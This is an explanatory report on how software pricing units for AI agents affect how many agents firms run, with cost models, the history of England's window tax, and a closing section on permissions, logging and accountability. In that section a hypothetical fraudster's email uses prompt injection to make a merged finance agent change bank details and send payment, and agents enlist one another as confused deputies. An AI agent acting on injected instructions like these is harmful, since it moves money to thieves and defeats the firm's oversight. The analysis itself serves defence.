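# How software pricing units shape the number, size and oversight of AI agents

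## What is billed and what counts as an agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal someone has given it, using tools such as a database or an email account. Firms buy agents from business software vendors or build their own on models they rent from AI companies. In both cases, the billing unit is whatever the supplier counts to work out the charge, such as the people who use the agents, the agents themselves, the text the model reads and writes, the actions it takes, or the results it produces. A firm can give the same work to one agent or to fifty, and the billing unit affects which arrangement costs less. The arrangement also affects how well anyone can monitor the agents, restrict them, or find out who is responsible for a mistake.

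### Counting the agents in one finance department

Take a finance department that gives three jobs to agents. One agent matches invoices, comparing each supplier's bill with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. Another prepares payment runs, the batches of approved invoices that go to the bank. The last answers suppliers who email to ask where their money is. The department keeps books for two subsidiaries. (The department and its headcounts are made up; the products and prices are real.)

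The number of agents in this department depends on what is counted. Somebody wrote three agent definitions, each with a set of instructions, a choice of model and a list of tools. On a busy morning, eight copies of the matching agent, one of the payment agent and three of the supplier agent are running, which makes twelve agent instances. The system that issues accounts shows six agent identities, because each job has a separate account for each of the two subsidiaries. Each copy of the matching agent has also started two subagents, one to read the scanned invoice and one to find the purchase order, which adds sixteen pieces of running software that nobody in the department set up by hand.

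Three, twelve, six and sixteen are all correct counts, so a number of agents is nearly meaningless without a definition of what is being counted. S&P Global's *Pricing the agentic enterprise* (2026) reports that the supply chain vendor Blue Yonder has about 800 agents in customer experience alone. That figure could refer to designs, copies or accounts.

The counts can also change independently of one another. In one Microsoft example, a single definition, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, produces five identities for a "Sales Assistant Agent", one each for North America, South America, enterprise customers, smaller businesses and startups. Several agents can also share one identity. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project used to do so. Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience* says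 that newly created agents get their own identity by default, while older ones continue to share. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents in one piece of work. Vendors' terms do little to clarify what is being counted. Microsoft uses "instance" for a deployment with its own ID and credentials, which is closer to an identity than to a running copy.

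A supplier can charge for any of these. Oracle charges per custom agent, which appears to mean per definition. For Windows 365 for Agents, a service that gives an agent a virtual desktop to work on, Microsoft charges $0.40 per virtual machine per hour, so the bill depends on how many machines are running and for how long. During the preview of Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, customers assigned licences to agents, each with its own identity. Microsoft then moved the licence to the human user, as Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* explains. Subagents mostly add to the bill indirectly, through the text they consume.

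### The units and what they cost

The oldest pricing unit in business software is the seat, a licence for one named human user. Microsoft sells Agent 365 as a standalone product for $15 per user per month, and each licence covers every agent that user uses, manages or sponsors. A finance team of ten would pay $150 a month whether it used three agents or thirty.

Charging by the agent is less simple than it sounds. Oracle lists custom agents for its human resources software at $50 per "AI Agent per Authorized User", with a minimum of ten, so each unit covers one agent for one authorized user. In a forum post, *Clarification on Pricing for Custom Agents in Oracle AI Agent Studio*, a customer planning three agents, with three, two and five users, asked how the minimum would apply. The order comes to $500 if the minimum applies to the three agents together, and $1,500 if it applies to each agent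 separately.

AI companies measure what a model reads and writes in tokens, which are small pieces of text. The usual bill, as OpenAI sets it out, has separate rates for input, cached input and output. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million output tokens. Prompt caching lowers the rate for input that the model has recently processed, in this case to $0.20 per million. If the matching agent reads 20,000 tokens for an invoice and writes 1,000, the cost without caching is 20 cents. If 15,000 of the tokens it reads are standing instructions already in the cache, the cost drops to a little over 8 cents.

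An action is one step of a kind the vendor has defined, such as updating a customer record or answering a question from a knowledge base. Salesforce introduced this unit for Agentforce, its line of agents, in May 2025 at $0.10 per action. An outcome is a result the customer cares about, however many steps it takes. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists both the action price and a price of $2 for each resolution by its help agent. For the finance department, the equivalent would be a fee for each supplier query the agent settles.

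Industrial software has more unusual pricing units. S&P Global found no pricing standard in August 2026. It reports that Phaidra, whose agents run cooling systems in data centres, charges by the megawatt of site capacity, so the number of agents does not affect the customer's bill.

### Credits, hybrid plans and who designs the agents

Many vendors sell credits, a prepaid currency that customers spend at published rates on different kinds of use. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists 20 credits for a standard action, 16 for an advanced prompt, 400 for a help agent resolution, 400 for a sales lead that an agent works on, and 75,000 for reconciling a million rows of customer data at the base rate. At the list price of $500 per 100,000 credits, each credit costs half a cent. Customers therefore need the rate card to tell whether they are paying for effort, actions or outcomes. Salesforce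 also reserves the right to change the rates, so the relative price of two agent designs can change even if the price of a credit doesn't.

Hybrid plans combine a per-seat fee with metered use. With Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software for smaller firms, a firm pays for its human users and separately buys credits for the Payables Agent, which handles incoming invoices. Microsoft charges 50 credits per invoice plus 5 for each invoice line, which comes to 6,500 credits in its example of 100 invoices a month with three lines each. *Dynamics 365 Business Central agent capabilities* (2025) lists a pay-as-you-go rate of one cent per credit, which Microsoft then called a message. At that rate, the example comes to $65 a month, or 65 cents an invoice.

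The Payables Agent also shows why it matters who designs the system. Microsoft counts each invoice as ten agent actions and decides what runs behind the mailbox. The department can choose whether to use the agent, but it can't save money by merging those actions or splitting the agent. If the billing unit affects the design of a product like this, it presumably does so through the vendor's costs.

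By contrast, a firm that builds directly on a model and pays by the token chooses the definitions, identities and subagents itself, although a lead agent like Fable 5.2 makes some of the decisions about subagents while it runs. Oracle's customers are somewhere in between. They can use Oracle's agent templates and make small changes to them at no extra charge. According to Oracle's *When do I need a Custom AI Agent Subscription*, they need a paid subscription once they create a new agent, add integrations or change an agent's purpose.

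### Which units vendors use now

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) is the most careful count of current practice. Pratik Gupta works at the payments company Stripe but did the study independently. He coded 75 products from their public price pages as they stood on September 16 and 17, 2026. The full 2026 Forbes AI 50 list supplied 52 of them, because OpenAI and Anthropic each count twice, once for their developer service and once for their consumer app. Gupta added 14 cloud platforms that sell AI services and nine products chosen for their unusual pricing, and excluded those nine from all percentages.

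Each product got one main code, based on the plan a typical self-service buyer would choose. Of the 52 AI products, 23 publish no price, so the shares cover only the other 29.

| How the product charges | AI products (29) | Cloud platforms (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage quota | 16 | 2 |
| Metered use, paid afterwards | 7 | 11 |
| Prepaid credits | 2 | 0 |
| Seat plus a usage add-on | 2 | 0 |
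| Flat seat | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Capacity sold in the vendor's own credits | 0 | 1 |

The typical AI company sells a flat subscription with a cap on use, while the typical cloud platform charges by usage. Outcome pricing is rare. Sierra, which makes customer service agents, is the only one of the 29 that uses it, and the three outcome-priced products in the hand-picked group are also in customer service. One of them, Intercom's Fin, charges $0.99 per resolved conversation, with a minimum of 50 a month.

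The evidence on established software firms is Gupta's timeline of ten companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe and GitHub, that had publicly announced AI products or new prices since 2023. They mostly kept per-seat pricing and added usage-based charges. Only Notion moved an AI feature from a flat add-on to credits. Because Gupta picked the ten from firms that had made such announcements, they can't be treated as representative of the industry.

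The 55% share for quota subscriptions is a fairly robust description of these pages. Nine products could have been coded in two ways, and the share stayed between 45% and 61% under every combination of those codes. The coding is less reliable. A second person recoded 15 randomly chosen products and agreed on the pricing model for eight of the eleven that had public prices, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.52. For the other three, Notion, Vercel and Salesforce's Agentforce, the coders agreed on the prices but not on which layer of a hybrid plan was the main one, and a hybrid plan may not have a main layer.

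Price pages are also marketing. Large customers negotiate, and products with no public price more often direct visitors to a demo or a salesperson, so contracts for big agent deployments could look quite different. Gupta doesn't know which way that biases the shares. Outsiders can't yet check the dataset because Stripe hasn't approved its release. The sample also covers AI products in general, and several of the sixteen quota subscriptions sell generated video, images or music, so 55% is not the share of agents sold by quota subscription.

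A separate review by the consultancy Bain covers AI companies and seat-based software firms adding an AI meter. It finds that about 35% charge for effort (tokens, credits), 55% for output and 10% for outcomes. Output here means a finished piece of work, such as an updated record, that the customer pays for whether or not it proves useful. Bain also finds that about four in five vendors sell capacity, a fixed amount with no refund for what goes unused. Its results look different from Gupta's table partly because Gupta mostly coded the package and Bain the meter inside it, and one product can be a quota subscription whose quota counts outputs. Both find that outcome pricing is a small part of the market, centred on customer support.

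### Watching, restricting and tracing the agents

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails the department and asks it to send future payments to a new bank account. The supplier agent updates the record, and on Thursday the payment agent sends the money.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can see what an agent did, and why, in time to act. Here, the financial controller would have to spot the changed account, and the email that led to it, before Thursday. Separate identities help only if the logs use them. Microsoft Graph is the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft's logs of requests to Graph record agent identities as ordinary applications, so an investigator has to combine those logs with sign-in records to tell which entries came from agents.

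Permission scoping means limiting which data and tools each agent can reach. The usual standard is least privilege, which means an account holds only the permissions its job needs. An agent that answers questions about payment dates, for example, does not need to edit bank details. If the department's three agents share one identity, that account needs the permissions for all three jobs, and Microsoft advises developers to treat a shared identity as having a "broader blast radius". An agent with delegated access works within the permissions of the person it is helping, while an agent with own access, such as a payment agent running overnight, has permissions granted to the agent itself.

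Accountability means being able to trace an action to an agent and then to a person or firm responsible for it. The misdirected payment should be traceable to the supplier agent's identity and from there to its sponsor, the person recorded as responsible for the agent. When a sponsor leaves the firm, Microsoft automatically transfers the role to the sponsor's manager.

For the price list to have contributed to the stolen payment, two things would have to be true. First, the billing unit would have to affect granularity, which is how finely the department divides a fixed body of work among agents. A firm that pays per agent might have its payment agent also handle supplier queries to save a licence. Price lists can show how much this would save, but not whether any firm has done it. Second, the change in granularity would have to weaken oversight, making the merged agent harder to watch, restrict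 or trace than the two it replaced. But a single agent with tight permissions and good logs may be easier to supervise than two that share an account.

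## How a price changes the number of agents a firm runs

A billing unit can affect how finely a firm divides work among agents only if dividing it differently changes what the firm pays. A short cost model shows when that happens and roughly how much the bill changes, but it is not evidence of what firms have done.

### The cost of one more agent

Suppose a firm divides a fixed body of work among n agents. Its total cost over some period is:

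C(n) = sU + an + tT(n) + xA(n) + rR + G(n)

| Term | What the firm pays for |
|---|---|
| sU | the price per user times the number of human users |
| an | the price per agent times the number of agents |
| tT(n) | the price per token times the tokens the agents read and write |
| xA(n) | the price per action times the number of actions |
| rR | the price per outcome times the number of outcomes |
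| G(n) | the firm's own cost of building, securing and supervising the agents, including the losses it expects from their mistakes |

In most contracts several of these prices are zero. Tokens, actions and the firm's own costs appear as T(n), A(n) and G(n) because they can change when the firm divides the work differently. A single token price, t, replaces the separate rates for input, cached and output tokens.

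To find out whether one more agent is worth having, subtract the cost of n agents from the cost of n + 1. If the extra agent doesn't change the number of users or outcomes, those two terms cancel:

C(n + 1) − C(n) = a + tΔT + xΔA + ΔG

Here Δ is the change the extra agent causes, so ΔT is T(n + 1) − T(n). The extra agent pays for itself if a + tΔT + xΔA + ΔG is below zero. If the price per agent, a, is positive, the agent therefore has to save more than a in total on tokens, actions and the firm's own costs.

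A firm that uses one agent for both payment runs and supplier emails might be able to split it in two for an extra $15 a month. Each new agent would need shorter instructions, saving 5,000 input tokens per run, or 10 million tokens over 2,000 runs a month. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, that saves $80 a month, more than the split costs. If the instructions were already cached, at $0.20 per million, the saving would be only $2, and the split would save the firm money only if it also cut other costs by more than $13 a month.

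The rule compares designs that differ by one agent. A firm that adds agents until the next one would no longer lower its total cost will find the cheapest number only if each extra agent saves less than the one before. Otherwise it has to compare the total costs of designs that are further apart, such as C(12) and C(3).

### Which prices affect the design

Seat charges affect a firm's decision to add an agent only if someone new will use or manage it. Under Microsoft's Agent 365 terms, for example, a sponsor from outside the licensed team would need another $15 licence.

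Outcome charges also don't affect how many agents the buyer would choose if the number of outcomes stays the same. The vendor keeps what is left of the outcome fees after paying for tokens and other running costs, so the vendor, rather than the buyer, has a reason to look for the cheapest number of agents. But the buyer may still bear part of the loss when an agent makes a mistake, and the vendor has no financial reason to consider that part unless the contract makes the vendor pay for it.

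A charge per action can make it expensive to split a job into many small steps, even within one piece of software. Cloudflare, which runs other companies' software on its network, sells a service for jobs with many steps. According to Cloudflare's *Workflows pricing adds per-step billing* (2026), it would start charging for each step no earlier than August 10, 2026, and sleeping or waiting for an event counts as a step. A developer who combined two steps into one would therefore pay for one fewer step.

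When GitHub changed the pricing unit for Copilot, its coding assistant, it also changed users' incentive to combine tasks in one session. From July 2025, each session of Copilot's coding agent used one "premium request", however complex the task (GitHub, 2025). A session began when the user asked for a new pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) or for changes to an existing one. Ten small fixes in one pull request could use one premium request, while ten separate pull requests used ten. On June 1, 2026, GitHub replaced premium requests with token-based credits because, it said, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same (GitHub, 2026). Combining tasks in one session now saves money only if it reduces the number of tokens used.

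The effect of token charges on the number of agents is the hardest to predict, because T depends on much more than that number. *The Harness Effect* (2026) examines the harness, the code around a model that controls what history and tool descriptions it receives and how often it retries. On the workload in that study, changing the harness changed the bill by more than the full spread of prices among the models. Twelve well-built agents could therefore use fewer tokens than three poorly built ones.

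The firm may not know ΔT in advance either. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that agents' token use on coding tasks, especially of input tokens, varies widely and is hard to predict, because an agent can take a different path each time it runs. To compare two designs, a firm would probably have to build both and run each many times.

### Twelve finance processes

Suppose a larger finance department has 12 processes, such as invoice matching, expense checks and bank reconciliation. It can run one agent for each process, or three agents that handle four processes each. The second option uses nine fewer agents, or 108 fewer agent-months a year.

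Merging saves $1,620 a year at $15 per agent per month, and $216,000 a year at $2,000 per agent per month. Both prices are illustrative. The lower is about what a firm pays for a software licence, and the higher is for an agent priced more like a member of staff.

The department has to weigh the saving against the change in G. Somebody must combine the instructions, sort out the permissions and test all 12 processes again. Suppose this takes 100 hours at $100 an hour, or $10,000, and the merged agents' wider permissions add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a misdirected $200,000 payment. The added risk alone creates expected losses of $2,000 a year, more than the $1,620 saving.

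At $2,000 per agent per month, the saving covers the $10,000 rebuilding cost in under three weeks, and the merger would have to cause more than one such misdirected payment a year to cancel the saving. If the department spreads the $10,000 over three years, merging breaks even at about $49 per agent per month. These inputs are guesses, but even if both costs were ten times as large, the break-even price would be about $490, still far below $2,000. At $15, merging saves money only if the extra costs stay below $1,620 a year, which would cover about 16 hours of staff time and no mistakes.

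Token costs could also easily exceed the smaller saving of $135 a month. That amount buys about 17 million uncached input tokens for Fable 5.2. At 20,000 tokens an invoice, the invoice-matching agent from the earlier example would read that many tokens to process about 840 invoices.

A department designing its agents from scratch has no rebuilding costs, so it weighs the saving against only the $2,000 in expected losses. This lowers its break-even price to about $19. Modest prices are therefore more likely to influence the design of new systems than to make departments rebuild existing ones.

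The sign of ΔG is also uncertain. If three agents are easier to secure and supervise than twelve, merging could be worthwhile even without a per-agent charge. Anyone who later saw the three agents and the price list might wrongly conclude that the price caused the merger.

### Changing the agents or changing the count

So far n has been both the number of agents that do the work and the number the vendor bills for, but these can differ. If the vendor bills for m agents, the charge is am, while the tokens and the cost of supervision still depend on how the work is actually divided.

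A firm can respond to a per-agent price by changing its architecture so that fewer agents do the work and m falls with n. It can also relabel its agents without changing how they divide the work. For example, it could register only a front agent that forwards requests to twelve others. Where the vendor counts identities, the twelve could share an account. Either way, the firm pays for one agent while twelve do the work.

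Putting several agents under one shared account is likely to be much cheaper than rebuilding them as a single agent. At $15 per agent per month, cutting the number of billed agents from twelve to one saves $1,980 a year, perhaps for an afternoon's work. A price too low to justify merging the agents may therefore still justify a shared account. The firm would have to weigh the saving against the risk of breaking the vendor's terms and the loss of separate entries in its logs.

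Tax research gives some reason to expect firms to relabel agents before they change how many they run. In *Buenas Notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a review of how people respond to dividing lines in tax rules, the economist Joel Slemrod describes a ranking he had proposed earlier. In this ranking, people most readily change the timing of a transaction, then how they account for it, and last their real behaviour, such as how much they work or save. He considers much of the evidence broadly consistent with the ranking but says the ranking lacks a satisfactory explanation. No published study appears to have tested it on software licences for agents.

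The boundary between relabelling and real change isn't sharp. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers brought out a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. Indonesia's lower tax on motorcycles led to a three-wheeled "motorcycle" with benches for up to eight passengers. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, treat such products as a response to how a tax system divides goods into categories. If a software vendor charged for agents but not for tools, a developer could package an agent as a tool that another agent calls. This would be a real redesign, but one made mainly because of how the contract defines an agent.

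Slemrod cites Yoram Barzel's 1976 argument that a tax can't cover every attribute of a good, so people shift towards the attributes it leaves out. A charge per agent usually leaves out how much each agent does, so it encourages firms to run fewer, bigger agents, with more tools and longer instructions.

### Thresholds and volume tiers

Many price lists have steps, and a step can matter much more than the average price. Economists divide these steps into kinks, where the price of additional units changes, and notches, where the whole bill jumps (Kleven, *Bunching*, 2016).

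A vendor might charge $500 a month for up to ten agents and $2,000 a month for up to fifty. The eleventh agent would then add $1,500 to the monthly bill, and the twelfth would add nothing. A department with twelve agents could merge two pairs to get down to ten and save $18,000 a year, or $9,000 per merger. Going below ten would save nothing more on the licence. At a flat price of $15 per agent a month, each merger would save $180 a year.

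If many firms faced this plan, an unusually large number should have exactly ten agents and very few should have eleven or twelve. Economists call the cluster below the threshold bunching. The gap above the threshold distinguishes a notch from a kink, which also produces a cluster. A notch raises the bill so sharply that even a buyer who gives little attention to prices has a reason to stay just below it.

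Volume discounts can instead increase the number of agents. Suppose agents cost $20 each, but the price falls to $10 for all of them once a firm has twenty. Fifteen agents cost $300 and twenty cost $200, so a firm with fifteen saves $100 by registering five more that do nothing. If the discount applied only to agents beyond the twentieth, the firm would have no reason to do this. Minimum orders have a milder effect. A firm that must buy ten units, as in Oracle's list for custom agents, can add agents at no further charge until it has used all ten units.

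Vendors of ordinary automation software have argued with their customers over such limits. In the forum thread *Pay-As-You-Go Pricing*, a customer of the automation company Activepieces complained that eleven flows (automated sequences of steps) would cost $150 or more. This is one person's account, so it is weak evidence of the price, and it does not show how customers responded.

A competitor, n8n, went further and removed its limit on active workflows from every plan in August 2025. n8n's *Build without limits* says customers shouldn't pay by the number of workflows they build, and that the enterprise price now depends on how often workflows run. A workflow isn't necessarily an agent, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Splitting a workflow no longer brings a customer closer to a cap, though it can still cost more if the parts run separately.

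Not everyone moves away from a notch. Slemrod describes a study of Pakistani income tax in which Kleven and Waseem found clear bunching, but also many people just above the thresholds who would have had more money after tax if they had earned slightly less. Kleven and Waseem concluded that most wage earners could not easily adjust. A firm whose agents belong to several teams might stay at eleven agents for similar reasons.

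### The window tax

England's window tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851, is a case where researchers have measured how people rebuild to avoid a per-unit charge. The government wanted to tax wealth and used windows as a stand-in because an assessor could count them from the street. Oates and Schwab (2015) used local tax records in *The Window Tax* to find out what householders did.

The main sample has 496 homes from 1747 to 1757, mostly in the market town of Ludlow. Houses with nine or fewer windows were exempt from the window tax. For houses with ten to fourteen windows, the tax was 6 pence a year on every window in the house. The rate rose to 9 pence for houses with fifteen to nineteen windows and to a shilling (12 pence) for those with twenty or more. The tenth window therefore cost 5 shillings a year in tax, when the average annual income was a little under 400 shillings.

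| Threshold | Homes two windows below | Homes one window below | Homes at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 windows | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 15 windows | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

Altogether, 43% of the homes had exactly one window fewer than a threshold. Architecture seems unlikely to explain this clustering, especially since it moved with the threshold. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a second sample of 170 houses from 1761 to 1765, 27.4% had seven windows, while 5.1% had six and 2.9% had eight. In the earlier sample, only 3.0% had seven. The second sample came from Wiltshire and Hampshire, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison of the same houses.

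To estimate the harm, Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households with different demands for windows, and adjusted the model until its results resembled the Ludlow data. In the simulation, the tax reduced the average number of windows from 16.2 to 14.1. The welfare loss, meaning what households lost beyond the tax they paid, was 13.4% of the revenue. For households at the two thresholds, it was 62% of the tax they paid. Those with nine windows paid no tax, so they lost only light and air.

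The bunching data are stronger evidence than the welfare figures. In the simulation, 21.9% of homes had nine windows and 13.3% had fourteen, against 18.8% and 17.7% in the records, so the fit is only approximate. The simulation also implies that a 10% rise in the price of windows would reduce demand by about 1.5%, but Oates and Schwab have no outside check on that figure. If it is right, people responded strongly to a notch even though they were not very sensitive to the price of a window.

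Besides altering their buildings, some people evaded the window tax by boarding up windows until the collector had gone, or by storing a few sacks of grain in a living room to make it look like exempt business premises. In 1747 Parliament set a fine of 20 shillings for each blocked window that a householder reopened without notice, which was 20 to 40 times the annual tax on it. Evasion seems to have fallen, which is why Oates and Schwab trust the window counts from the following decade. Without such enforcement, it would have been much harder to tell whether a low count meant fewer windows or more evasion.

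The definition of the unit also caused trouble. In 1848, a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in his coal cellar wall. For tenements, assessors counted all the flats in a building together. *The Window Tax* (Schwab and Oates, 2014), an earlier version of the article, gives the example of two flats with six windows each, which were taxed at the rate for a house with twelve. A software vendor must similarly choose whether to count agents by department, by subsidiary or across the whole firm. Counted together, small departments could cross a threshold that none would reach alone.

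Some of the harm fell on people outside the taxed house. In 1781, a doctor traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in Carlisle to a house whose occupants had blocked up their windows. He may have been wrong about the cause, but the simulation could not have included such deaths, because it measures only what windows were worth to the households that chose them. G(n) has the same gap because it counts only the firm's own expected losses. If merging agents makes it easier for a thief to steal from the firm's suppliers, G(n) leaves out any loss the suppliers bear.

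The study shows that charging for a countable part can change how people build. It can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on agents, because a software buyer can often negotiate or change vendors, while a householder could not switch to another tax authority.

### Other reasons and the missing measurement

Price may well be a minor influence on how many agents a firm runs. A firm may need separate agents because two processes require different models or tools, or data that one team isn't allowed to share with another. The number also depends on how the firm is organised. In Microsoft's example, five sales assistant identities are divided by region and type of customer, and a firm might keep that division at almost any plausible licence price.

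Buyers also care about quality. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models. It describes overall demand as insensitive to price and finds heavy use of expensive models, although hobbyists were very cost-sensitive. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds a stronger response, with preliminary estimates that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Both studies are about demand for models and tokens, and a firm could double its token use without adding an agent.

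No published study appears to measure how the price of an agent, or of any other billing unit, changes the number of agents a firm runs. The nearest attempt is in an appendix to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), a study of how quickly AI models lose their market value. Zhang, Zhang and Xu used OpenRouter data to try to estimate how the number of tokens per request, a rough measure of how complex the work was, responds to the price per token.

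Researchers could not establish whether a higher price raises or lowers the number of tokens used per request. One method implied that a 10% higher price goes with about 1.2% fewer tokens per request, and another implied about 1.9% more. The second result relied on statistical instruments that failed a test of consistency with one another. The effect is hard to isolate because developers send complicated jobs to more capable models, so differences in tokens per request partly reflect which jobs each model gets. Among coding agents, the average rose from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price of a given level of quality fell. Cheaper tokens, better models and harder tasks may all have contributed.

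GitHub and n8n could probably come closer to an answer. GitHub's records should show whether customers ran more and shorter Copilot sessions after June 2026, and n8n's should show whether customers who had been at the workflow limit split their workflows after n8n removed the limit. New models and features arrived over the same months, so a convincing study would also need to compare them with customers whose prices had not changed.

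## What merging or splitting agents does to oversight

Merging or splitting agents, whatever the reason, affects what each agent can do, how easily an investigator can follow the work, and who is responsible for mistakes. The claims about permissions and logs rest mostly on established security principles and worked examples. The evidence on responsibility is better because researchers ran two large sets of experiments on teams of agents in 2026, though in simulations rather than real firms.

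### What a merged agent can do

The three jobs in the finance department need at least six permissions.

| Permission | Matching agent | Payment agent | Supplier agent | One merged agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and purchase orders | Yes | | | Yes |
| Approve matched invoices | Yes | | | Yes |
| Send payment runs to the bank | | Yes | | Yes |
| Look up payment dates | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
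| Read email from outside the firm | | | Yes | Yes |
| Edit suppliers' bank details | | | Yes | Yes |

A merged agent holds all three sets, so it could change bank details and send money even while it is only telling a supplier when a payment is due. This matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has put into text it reads. If the fraudster's email contained such instructions, the merged agent could change the account, approve a false invoice and pay it in a single run. With three separate agents, the email reaches only the supplier agent, which can't approve invoices or send payments.

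The merged agent can still technically satisfy least privilege, since its job now includes all three tasks and requires all six permissions, but the rule then restricts very little.

Accountants have a related rule called separation of duties, under which no one can complete a risky transaction alone. A clerk who can both add suppliers and pay them could invent a supplier and send it money.

The department in the earlier example had already divided those duties between two agents, but the fraud still worked because the payment agent paid whatever account was on record. A better split would let the agent that reads strangers' email request changes to bank details but not make them. A clerk, or another agent that never reads outside email, would confirm each change by calling the phone number already on file.

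A second agent may be a weaker check than a second person. Suppose each checker misses one fraudulent request in twenty. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in 400. But two agents that run on the same model and read the same email could easily miss the same requests, and then the second check adds almost nothing. The phone call helps because it brings in information that the fraudster doesn't control.

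Using fewer agents may also be more secure. Every agent identity needs a credential, a set of permissions and someone to remove both when the job ends, so each additional identity is another chance for an administrator to leave access open by mistake. Choosing the right permissions is also hard. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. If administrators respond by giving every agent slightly more access than it needs, twelve agents could have more unnecessary access in total than one agent whose permissions somebody reviewed carefully.

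A firm could also keep one agent definition and grant permissions task by task. The merged agent could edit bank details only while handling a confirmed change, and would lose that permission before preparing a payment run. This works better if the firm splits the work among agent instances, starting a new one for each task, because text from a malicious email could otherwise stay in the model's context (the text it takes as input) and influence the next task.

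Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow permissions, according to the trade site Enterprise Security Tech. The guidance warns that a compromised agent with too many permissions could approve payments while its log entries look legitimate.

### Why a split can fail

Separate permissions don't help much if one agent can get another to use its permissions for it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare had let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory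 and which the user had no permission to change. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there and, since it could, let it overwrite the billing records.

In the finance department, the supplier agent could ask the payment agent to pay an invoice today. If the payment agent uses its own permissions to do so, the fraudster has reached the bank through the supplier agent, even though that agent has no access to the bank. To find out what an attacker could do by controlling one agent, the firm therefore has to count that agent's permissions and those of every agent that will carry out its requests, directly or through other agents. If all three agents accept any request from one another, each has the same effective permissions as the merged agent. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, and each pair is a possible route for an attack unless the firm blocks it.

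A shared credential undoes the split more directly, since every agent that uses it can do whatever the account can do. The supplier agent's instructions may forbid it to send payments, but the credential still permits them, and an injected instruction might override the ban.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both names a file and carries the right to use it. Under this scheme, a Tymshare user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file. The equivalent for agents is to send proof of the requester's permissions with each request, so the receiving agent can refuse anything the requester had no right to ask for.

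Common login standards do only part of this. OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind many of the screens that ask a user to let one app access another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person consents at the time and that access is delegated only once, from one program to one service. Developers who use it unmodified for agents end up either letting the agent reuse the person's credential or giving the agent a broad, fixed key. Both make it hard for the service to identify who is acting.

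One proposed extension, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would require systems to check the whole chain of delegation and ensure that no agent passes on more permissions than it has. If the financial controller let a lead agent prepare payments of up to $20,000, the lead agent could let a subagent read one invoice but couldn't let it prepare a $50,000 payment. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets a firm cap the length of the chain.

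This works well for a lead agent and its subagents. It is less useful for a payment agent that has its own access instead of using the permissions of whoever contacts it. That agent needs a rule about whose requests to accept, such as paying only invoices that the matching agent has approved.

### Following the work between agents

When one agent instance reads the fraudulent email, edits the bank details and sends the payment, all three steps appear in order in one record. With separate agents, the email is in one record and the payment in another. In the earlier example, the two agents never exchanged a message and were connected only by a bank account number in the supplier database.

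Merging agents doesn't always produce a single record, though. If the department merged its three definitions and ran twelve copies of the result, it would still have twelve records, and the email and the payment could easily be in different ones.

Small agents are easier to monitor because their normal behaviour is easier to define. Monitoring software can raise an alert the first time a payment agent tries to edit a supplier record. A merged agent routinely edits records and sends payments, so the software has to look for suspicious combinations, such as a payment soon after a change of account. Small agents' activity records are also shorter and quicker to read, provided the investigator knows which ones to open.

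To reconstruct the theft, the investigator would need the email and its sender, the identity and instance of the supplier agent that read it, the old and new bank details, and the version of the record that the payment agent used on Thursday. If one agent had asked another to act, the investigator would also need the request, the agent that made it, the person whose authority started the chain, and the permissions in use at each step. If all the agents logged the same case number, the investigator would not have to match entries by timestamp.

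Booth and colleagues propose work on much of this, including linking actions to an agent's own identity and tracking where its prompts and data came from. Their questions to the public include how to make the logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action to a human authorization.

Each hand-off between agents adds a link that can be missing. If 98% of hand-offs leave a usable link and failures are independent, an investigator can rebuild 98% of chains with one hand-off, 90% of chains with five, and 67% of chains with twenty. Real failures are probably not independent. If one tool never records which agent called it, every chain through that tool is broken, however many agents are added elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how the number of hand-offs affects the speed or accuracy of human reviewers.

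Even a complete message log can mislead overseers about what information an agent had when it acted. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a group of users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one of its simulated environments, groups of 4, 8 or 16 users ordered food or booked a trip together, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. When a team placed an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request, or had received it from its own user, in 94–99% of cases. But the request was in that agent's context then in only 47–67% of cases, because an agent could act before its waiting messages reached it.

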